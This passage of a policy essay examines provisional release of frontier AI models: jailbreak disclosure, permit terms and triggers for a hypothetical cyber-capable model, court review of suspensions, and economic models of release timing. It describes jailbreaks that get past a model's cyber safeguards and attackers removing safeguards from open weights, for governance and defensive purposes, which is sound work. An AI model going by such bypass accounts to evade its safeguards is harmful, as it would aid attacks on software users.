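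This process depends on people reporting their findings, and many don't know where to send them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that its contributors had to approach people they knew at the companies. Anthropic has opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks and promised a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. A permit could require developers to have both a reporting programme and a team like this.

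Chinese emergency planning offers a way to connect triggers to responses. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes national guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into four severity levels and divide the work into preparation, early warning, response and recovery. A separate voluntary framework, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Under a provisional release, crossing a yellow line could start a review while the model stayed available. The national guidelines also call on companies to assess their own response after an emergency, a subject OpenAI asked its outside investigators not to examine.

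### Taking a model away from people who use it

A developer that withdraws a model needs a replacement. When Fable's classifiers block a request, Anthropic already sends it to Opus 4.8. A developer could redirect all of a withdrawn model's requests in the same way, but only if it keeps an older model running with enough servers for the extra traffic. Business customers also have to test the older model in advance. A hospital's software, for example, might stop working if the older model formats its answers differently.

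Users depend more on a model the longer it is available. *Deployment Corrections* points out that they may come to rely on a new model's capabilities, which makes it harder to restrict. In De Mooy's view, universities, health systems and banks now depend on something uncertain, after customers discovered in June that a government decision could cut off an important supplier without warning. To limit this dependence, a permit could forbid customers from using a provisional model for anything essential unless they had a tested alternative.

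Customers need notice before the developer withdraws a model, but attackers can also use that notice to learn how long they have left. The developer can instead block the dangerous function immediately and give customers a month's notice before withdrawing the rest. If the whole model is dangerous, there may be no time for notice, and customers will have only the fallback to protect them.

Many customers reach a model through a cloud company rather than its developer. When Fable returned on 1 July, Anthropic restored it on its own services first and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. A similar delay in removing access could leave a dangerous model running for thousands of customers. The permit should bind the cloud companies too, with a deadline for applying each restriction and a list of customers to warn. The cloud companies could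 run a drill before launch to find out whether they can meet the deadline.

These rules don't work for open weights, because downloaded copies keep running. If 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% obey an order to delete it, 1,000 people still have copies and can make more. They are probably the people the order was meant to stop. The developer should therefore publish the weights only after full release, and only if the evidence also covers what people can do with the model once they remove its safeguards.

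### Objections to giving officials this power

Officials who can suspend models could use that power against companies they dislike. The Cato Institute thinks this danger is especially great for AI because AI produces expressive content. It notes that Anthropic's only way to end the suspension in June was through private talks, and argues that this was worse in some respects than a formal licensing system, which would at least provide reasons and an appeal. Cato opposes licensing but wants Congress to set clear limits by law.

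Requiring written reasons only partly protects developers from unfair orders, since an official with a grudge can usually find a reason. Testing the same jailbreak on rival models would help more. If three other models gave the same dangerous answers and only one developer received an order, that developer would have strong evidence to show a judge.

Secret criteria make unfair treatment harder to prove. An agency has reason to keep some things secret, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and attackers could learn from them too. But De Mooy observes that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. An AI agency could likewise publish the capabilities it tests for and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret.

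Such a system may also favour large companies over small ones. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed its framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for it to be published. Publishing the rules would remove that advantage but not the cost of testing, which might be trivial for OpenAI but ruinous for a start-up. The rules could exempt models without dangerous capabilities, and a public laboratory could test small developers' models at a low price.

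Limits on who may use a provisional model can also favour some organisations unfairly. The government's list for Mythos 5 had about 100 organisations and no published criteria for joining. A fairer permit would set security and experience requirements and admit any organisation that meets them until the places run out.

Some critics expect temporary powers to become permanent, with good reason. Some emergency authorisations have lasted since 2013, and a national emergency over Iran has lasted since 1979. An end date on each order would not prevent this if officials could keep issuing new ones, so the power itself should expire too. De Mooy suggests returning the question to Congress if the reviewing authority repeatedly fails to report. Congress might renew the power out of habit, but it would at least have figures on how many models officials had restricted and for how long.

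Finally, a developer could argue that a suspension violates the First Amendment. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, since they are machine instructions that people can't read, but probably does protect what users write with a model's help. A suspension could therefore count as a prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that direct bans on publication are unconstitutional, but Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for models if it has proper procedures.

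The Supreme Court described such procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor could hold back a film only briefly before going to court, where the censor bore the burden of proof and the court had to decide promptly. No court has settled whether these requirements apply to AI models, but an agency that followed them would be in a stronger position if a court ruled that they did.

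### An agency's order or a judge's

An agency can act within hours, as the Commerce Department did with Fable. A judge lets the developer argue its case to someone who didn't propose the suspension, but usually needs help from experts to assess a jailbreak.

American safety law lets regulators stop some dangerous work themselves but requires a court order for other work. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the miners out immediately, and the mine's operator can challenge the order afterwards. In an ordinary factory, the government has to ask a federal court to stop the work. The court can act quickly, since a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes without hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days.

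Under Anthropic's draft bill, only a judge could suspend a model. Suspension would not always be slow, but the government would need its evidence ready, and in the first hours it may have only a few transcripts and a phone call from someone worried.

Suppose a newly reported jailbreak has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, leaving the model available does $200 million of harm a day. Suspending the model costs customers $5 million a day either way. The expected harm from leaving it available is $20 million a day, so waiting five days for a judge would add $100 million of expected harm to avoid $25 million of disruption. But there is a 90% chance that the jailbreak isn't dangerous, in which case the mistaken suspension costs $35 million if it lasts a week and $225 million if it lasts the 45 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for a first order.

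A short agency order followed by prompt court review would limit both kinds of harm. The agency could suspend a model for seven days on a credible report. To extend the suspension, it would have to file its evidence in court, and a judge would have to rule by the seventh day. The judge could hear classified evidence in private and appoint an independent expert. The agency must not be able to issue a second order on the same facts, or it could avoid court review by issuing a new order every week.

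This arrangement still favours the agency at first, and a small developer could lose its main customer after a week offline. It also relies on judges, who may defer to any official who mentions national security. Reproducible test results would give judges firmer evidence to examine.

### Terms for an invented model

Heron is a hypothetical model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Its ordinary tests are complete, but nobody yet knows whether its cyber safeguards will hold against skilled attackers. An agency permits its release on the following terms. The numbers are illustrative, and real ones would depend on the model.

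| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Length | 180 days, with hosted access only |
| Users | Up to 20,000 customers with verified identities; only 50 vetted organisations may use the strongest cyber functions |
| Evidence due | An independent laboratory reports on the cyber safeguards by day 150 |
| Reporting | Weekly for 30 days, then every two weeks; serious incidents and confirmed jailbreaks within 24 hours |
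| Technique trigger | A jailbreak works on more than 75% of 50 fixed harmful requests, and models on sale at launch can do fewer than half of the tasks it unlocks |
| Harm trigger | Heron plays a material part in a break-in at an outside organisation |
| Response | The developer and its resellers block the affected function within six hours; the agency may order a suspension of up to seven days, which only a judge can extend |
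| Return | The laboratory makes 300 fresh attempts and none succeeds |
| Notice | 30 days before an ordinary withdrawal; none before an urgent block, but an older model takes over immediately |
| Appeal | A federal court for suspensions; an independent panel, within five days, for everything else |
| Expiry | Ends on day 180 unless the developer applies by day 150; if it applies and the agency doesn't decide, the same limits continue until day 210, when the permission ends |

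At 9 a.m. on day 40, a researcher sends the developer a jailbreak, wording that gets past Heron's cyber safeguards. The developer passes it to the laboratory, which has tried it on the 50 requests by 3 p.m. It works on 46 of them, or 92%. Models that were on sale at launch can do only four of those 46 tasks, so the jailbreak meets the technique trigger.

The developer has until nine that evening. It redirects all requests to find or exploit software flaws to its previous model, while Heron still drafts letters and writes ordinary code. The 50 vetted organisations keep their access because they already had permission to use these functions. One cloud reseller can't block these functions separately, so it must take Heron offline for its customers overnight.

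The developer also searches its logs and finds that two other accounts have used similar wording since day 21. One of them obtained working attack code. The developer closes both accounts, warns the maker of the vulnerable software and reports the incident to the agency on day 41. Nobody has found a break-in, so Heron hasn't met the harm trigger.

On day 42 someone posts the wording online. The developer has trained a new classifier that blocks it, and asks to restore the function. But when the laboratory rephrases the requests, 12 of the 50 still get through. The developer argues that 24% is well below the 75% trigger, but the terms set a stricter test for return. Otherwise, a developer could restore a function after making the jailbreak only slightly less reliable. The agency orders the function suspended until day 49.

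The agency files its evidence in court on day 46. Three days later, after seeing the laboratory's results and hearing the developer's expert, the judge extends the suspension by 14 days. On day 56 the laboratory makes 300 attempts against a second classifier and none succeeds, so the upper bound on the success rate is about 1% for attacks like those it tried. The function returns on day 57. Ordinary customers have gone without it for 17 days, nearly as long as Fable was offline, but most could still use the rest of Heron.

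If the older models had managed 45 of the 46 tasks, the jailbreak would not have met the technique trigger, and the developer would have repaired the safeguard while the function stayed available. Amazon's finding would probably have led to the same outcome, if Anthropic's tests were right.

The 180 days keep running during the suspension, because a slow repair shouldn't give the developer more time on the market. The laboratory still has to report by day 150, and it now has one more technique to test. It should also find out why the monitor missed two accounts for 19 days, since blocking the function on day 40 did nothing about the attack code one of them already had.

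## When is it better to release and learn than to wait?

The terms for Heron are based on the assumption that releasing it early was sensible. Whether it was depends mainly on how much harm a small release can do and whether people learn more from it than from a few extra months of testing.

### What people lose by waiting

If Lantern, the invented hospital system, would prevent ten deaths a month across a country, waiting for a six-month trial would mean sixty preventable deaths. But nobody knows that Lantern works until the trial is over, and if it sends the wrong patients home, the delay saves lives. A provisional release to twenty hospitals also wouldn't prevent most of those sixty deaths, because patients at other hospitals would still go without Lantern.

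When the release of a general-purpose model is delayed, people can keep using the previous version, so they lose only the improvement. The developer may lose more than its customers do, because a three-month wait can take up 20 to 30% of the model's time on sale.

Another argument for early release is that some risks appear only in use. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that testing before release works well when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory and in the world, as drugs and building materials mostly do. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A short test in schools might show that a chatbot makes homework harder to assess and demotivates students, but miss the benefit of several years of personal tuition. A test of a social media algorithm could err the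 other way and miss harms that appear only once millions of people are using it.

The argument for releasing a system and learning from its use is a good one for common harms that a developer can count. It is weaker for rare and severe misuse, which monitoring may miss for a long time. It also doesn't apply to questions that a laboratory can answer without customers, such as whether a model can find flaws in a web browser.

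### A head start for defenders

An attacker has to find a flaw in the software and write code that exploits it. The software's maker has to find the same flaw, write a fix, test it, send it out and wait for customers to install it. If both sides get a better AI model on the same day, the attacker may still finish first.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race in weekly rounds. Each week, each side tries one step and succeeds with a probability that depends on its AI model. The developer chooses how long only defenders have access to the new model.

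One set of estimates implies that an attacker using Claude Mythos Preview needs about 7 weeks on average to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender using it needs about 10 weeks to ship a fix. An attacker who has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly 12 weeks, so a defender who gets Mythos Preview first can ship the fix before the exploit is ready. But customers then take about nine more weeks to install the fix, and attackers can study a published fix to work out the flaw, so slow installation wastes much of the advantage.

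In the simulations, giving both sides better models at the same time didn't help defenders much. As the shared model advanced from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders' losses barely changed. Withholding the new model from everyone also gave neither side an advantage. The best policy for Mythos Preview was to give only defenders access for 24 rounds, or 168 days, which brought the frequency of attacks back to 0.27.

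The direction of this result is more reliable than the number of days. Landolt and colleagues got the success rates by asking GPT-5.1 to play five kinds of security expert and judge each model from test results. They also had to choose a value for the cost of delay because no public data provided one. The best window also depends on the number of flaws, and halves to 12 weeks if there is one to fix instead of two. When they varied the success rates at random, some head start was still the best policy in 80 to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models.

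Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. Everyone who updated Firefox benefited, including people without access to the model.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The simulation leaves out competition between developers, so its attackers stay one model behind for as long as the developer chooses. In reality, another company's model may end that head start sooner.

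Other closed models caught up quickly. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. That same spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5's progress didn't automatically help attackers, because OpenAI hosts the model and can block dangerous requests and close accounts.

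Open-weight models matter more here because attackers can remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, counting from April. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported a similar warning from an AISI official in June. But AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

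The first evidence on Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was mixed. It was the best open-weight model yet at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest closed models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that the model still completed a simulated network attack and that Moonshot has since published its weights.

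If an open model catches up after four months, the last six weeks or so of a 168-day head start give defenders no advantage over attackers who use it. This is a reason to get a new model to defenders immediately. Four months is still long enough to ship a fix for many flaws and get most customers to install it, so the prospect of attackers soon having a similar model doesn't justify releasing the new one to everyone, though some people think it does.

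### Reasons to wait

Some harm can't be undone. A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, but it can't make stolen medical records private again. If the harm grows with the number of users, the risk of permanent harm is a reason to release to fewer people rather than to wait. The case for waiting is much stronger if one user could cause a catastrophe, because then even a small release carries most of the danger.

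Early release can also put people at risk without their consent. Delay hurts people who weren't asked too, such as patients at a hospital whose software nobody fixed in time, but many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one. A developer can partly avoid the problem by releasing first to users who agree to the risk, or to those whose job is to protect the people exposed to it.

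A small first release also gives the developer more reason to finish gathering evidence than a full release would. The record of conditional approvals suggests that developers have little incentive to do so once a product is on sale. A developer limited to a tenth of its market can gain the other nine-tenths by completing the required study, whereas a drug company with accelerated approval can already sell to most of the patients it wants.

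### A model with two periods

A simple calculation shows when early release is better than waiting. A system is harmful with probability q. In each period of full use, it produces a benefit B if it is safe or a harm H if it is harmful. A regulator can wait one period while testers study the system, and if it is harmful, they will discover this with probability t. Or the regulator can release the system immediately to a fraction f of users, and if it is harmful, their use will reveal this with probability d. Either way, everyone gets the system in the second period unless someone has found that it is harmful.

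Suppose q is 0.1, B is 100, H is 1,000, f is 0.1, d is 0.8 and t is 0.5.

| | Wait and test | Release to a fraction f |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 0 | f[(1 − q)B − qH] = −1 |
| Second period | (1 − q)B − q(1 − t)H = 40 | (1 − q)B − q(1 − d)H = 70 |
| Total | 40 | 69 |

Subtracting the first total from the second gives the gain from early release:

f(1 − q)B + qH(d − t − f) = 9 + 20 = 29

The small release loses 1 in the first period, because its expected harm is 10 and its expected benefit is 9. It makes up for this loss in the second period, when the regulator is less likely to give everyone a harmful system. In this example, early release remains better until d falls to 0.51, so even slightly better detection justifies the release if the harm stays small.

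That changes if the harm doesn't shrink with the number of users. One criminal among the first tenth of users might do as much damage with a cyberattack as he would after a full launch. The last f in the formula then becomes 1, and the gain of 29 turns into a loss of 61, because the system does a tenth of the good but carries all the danger. Better monitoring wouldn't prevent a loss, since early release would still lose 41 even if use always revealed the harm (d = 1).

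Most real cases fall between these extremes. With these numbers, early release is better than waiting if limits on access keep harm in the first period below 39% of what a full launch would cause. A regulator could ask a developer for evidence about whether harm would stay below that level, such as how many customers the developer has vetted and how quickly it can block them.

However, q may be unknown. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that drug regulators usually know what might go wrong, such as liver damage, and have established ways to estimate how likely it is. Regulators of frontier AI may face what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which there is no sound basis for assigning probabilities. Carpenter suggests that imagining possible disasters may then be at least as important as quantifying them.

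A regulator can sometimes decide without knowing q exactly. In this example, if the harm is smaller when there are fewer users, early release is better for any q up to about 27%. If the harm doesn't shrink, early release is better only when q is below about 1.4%. A regulator who thinks q is between 0.1% and 10% can therefore approve early release in the first case but has no basis for approving it in the second. The calculation still depends on H, and it can't include a disaster that nobody has thought of.

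The model also uses a fixed d, though fewer users usually means fewer chances to notice a problem. If d equaled f, so that releasing to a tenth of users revealed the harm with a probability of only 0.1, the gain of 29 would become a loss of 41. But testers can keep working after a release. If their findings are independent of what users reveal, the chance of discovering the harm rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the gain rises to 39.

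The two-period model also leaves out later AI systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) allows for safety knowledge losing value as AI becomes more capable. If half of it survives each step in capability, only a quarter survives two steps. What the developer learns from Heron's users might therefore be of little use for a much more capable successor. The two-period model also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so it ignores consent, and it assumes that someone acts when the harm is discovered.

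### What the economists assume

Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, when the usual example was whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that there is an extra reason to wait if building is irreversible and people will learn more about the land's value later. The OECD credits them and Henry, who published on the same question that year, with introducing quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

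The quasi-option value in the example above is 40. Waiting and testing is worth 40, but waiting without learning anything is worth nothing, because the regulator would refuse a release expected to lose 10 on the original odds.

An irreversible action can still be the right one. If the first tenth of users in the example could never be cut off, even after the harm was discovered, the expected loss would be 8 and early release would still gain 21. The result also assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which people learn only by going ahead. A biologist can study the medicinal plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down, but an oil company has to drill to find out how much oil is under the seabed, though a few exploratory wells may be enough.

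Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for adopting AI slowly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology raises growth but may turn out to cause a disaster, after which some industries can't stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe, so the best path is to adopt it slowly at first and speed up later.

In one model of technology adoption, a new technology starts with a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen only to about 8%. At the best pace, full adoption takes around 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster progress makes the best pace slower because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. In the model, private companies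 adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the harm.

These conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster appears at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. Making this assumption is like setting d equal to t in the two-period model, which turns the gain of 29 into a loss of 1. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn from early use and that preventing misuse could justify faster adoption. Their model also supports starting with the least dangerous uses and barring the others until the risk is lower.

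Gans assumes the opposite, that harm comes to light only through use. If a regulator can also withdraw the technology, the chance to learn favours faster adoption. Suppose B and H are as before and tests reveal nothing. If use would also reveal nothing, the regulator should refuse a full release when the chance of harm is above 1 in 11. If a single period of full use would reveal everything, and the regulator could then withdraw the system, it should accept a chance of up to 1 in 6. Gans finds that if adoption can't be reversed, an optimistic regulator should slow down, while a pessimistic one may still want to allow limited use because it would learn nothing by refusing altogether.

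Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman largely about facts. A regulator could examine past AI incidents to see which ones a longer test would have caught.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) looks at the same choice for a company buying AI. Greater uncertainty about how good future models will be makes waiting and small pilots more valuable. It does not make immediate full deployment more valuable if the payoff from that deployment rises in proportion to the quality of those models. This supports limited trials, but the company weighs its own costs and benefits, while a regulator must also count harm to others.

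Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask what a regulator should do if the developer learns in private. Their answer, which resembles a regulatory sandbox, is to charge the developer a fixed fee and let it experiment freely up to a hard limit, where it must stop. Below the limit, the developer has a strong incentive to respond to bad news. Because the regulator is more cautious, it would also want to stop whenever the developer does.

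The hard limit protects against a developer that is just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, knowing the same facts, would not. A tax that rises with each step can fail to stop such a developer, because months without an accident may keep the developer slightly too hopeful. The regulator can raise the limit as it learns more, but only on its own evidence, not because the developer seems confident. So a good laboratory report could justify raising Heron's cap of 20,000 customers, but a good sales record shouldn't.

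This result assumes that the developer always wants to go further than the regulator does, that development can't be undone, and that the regulator wants the best protection against the worst case. A regulator with its own access to a developer's logs would know more and could use a more flexible rule.

### A hospital tool, a hosted model and open weights

The table applies the two-period model to Lantern and to a model with strong cyber abilities. It keeps the earlier values of q, B, H and t, and all the other numbers are invented. Twenty hospitals treat 2% of patients. Vetted defenders produce 30% of the cyber model's benefit because their fixes also protect other people. They create 10% of its risk through theft or misuse, and their fixes reduce later harm by 40%.

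| First release | Benefit in the first period | Expected harm in the first period | Later harm avoided, compared with waiting | Gain over waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern in twenty hospitals, with a comparison group | 1.8 | 2 | 30 | 29.8 |
| Lantern in twenty hospitals, with error logs only | 1.8 | 2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Hosted cyber model, vetted defenders only | 27 | 10 | 20 | 37 |
| Hosted cyber model, everyone | 90 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
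| Open-weight cyber model | 90 | 100 | −50 | −60 |

Lantern is the easiest case. Its mistakes affect the hospitals' own patients, a doctor confirms each decision, and researchers can count how many patients get worse after going home. But nearly all the gain from early release comes from the comparison group. If the hospitals only log errors, they may learn no more than testers would from old records, and early release becomes slightly worse than waiting. The regulator should therefore allow early use of Lantern only in hospitals that join the trial.

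For the hosted cyber model, releasing to defenders first is the best option, even on the table's assumption that this teaches the developer nothing about misuse. That assumption is reasonable because vetted security teams don't behave like criminals. The gain comes from defenders fixing flaws before others get the model, as with a programme like Project Glasswing.

Here, releasing the hosted model to everyone is also slightly better than waiting. If H were twice as large, the public launch would be 60 worse than waiting, but releasing to defenders would still be 37 better. A regulator who is unsure how bad the harm could be should therefore prefer to release to defenders first.

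The period when only defenders have access should end when the safeguards have passed their tests, or be reviewed when an open model reaches the same level. After that, keeping ordinary customers out protects few people. The list of defenders also needs to include maintainers of widely used free software, who may have few staff and no security budget, because otherwise attackers will find flaws in their code first.

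Releasing open weights is worse than waiting, because once people have downloaded the model, neither the developer nor a regulator can act on what they learn. Attackers can also afford many attempts. At list prices, one long simulated attack cost AISI's testers about $85 with Opus 4.6, but would cost an estimated $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

An open-weight developer may reply that other open models already cause much of the same harm. If they already caused 40% of it, the loss of 60 would disappear, but only if honest users got none of the benefit from those models. If the other models also provide 40% of the benefit, the loss shrinks to 36. The reply is strongest when attackers will use another model that hospitals and companies won't, perhaps because they don't trust its developer.

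The argument that a similar model will soon be available anyway works less well when every developer uses it. Three companies might each hold back a dangerous model if they expected the others to do the same, but each might release its model because it expects the others to go first. A developer making this argument should therefore point to a model people can already download, rather than one it expects within months.

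Waiting to release a model's weights also delays the benefits of an open model, which people can run privately, adapt and study. But the developer could host the model for defenders first and decide later whether to release the weights.
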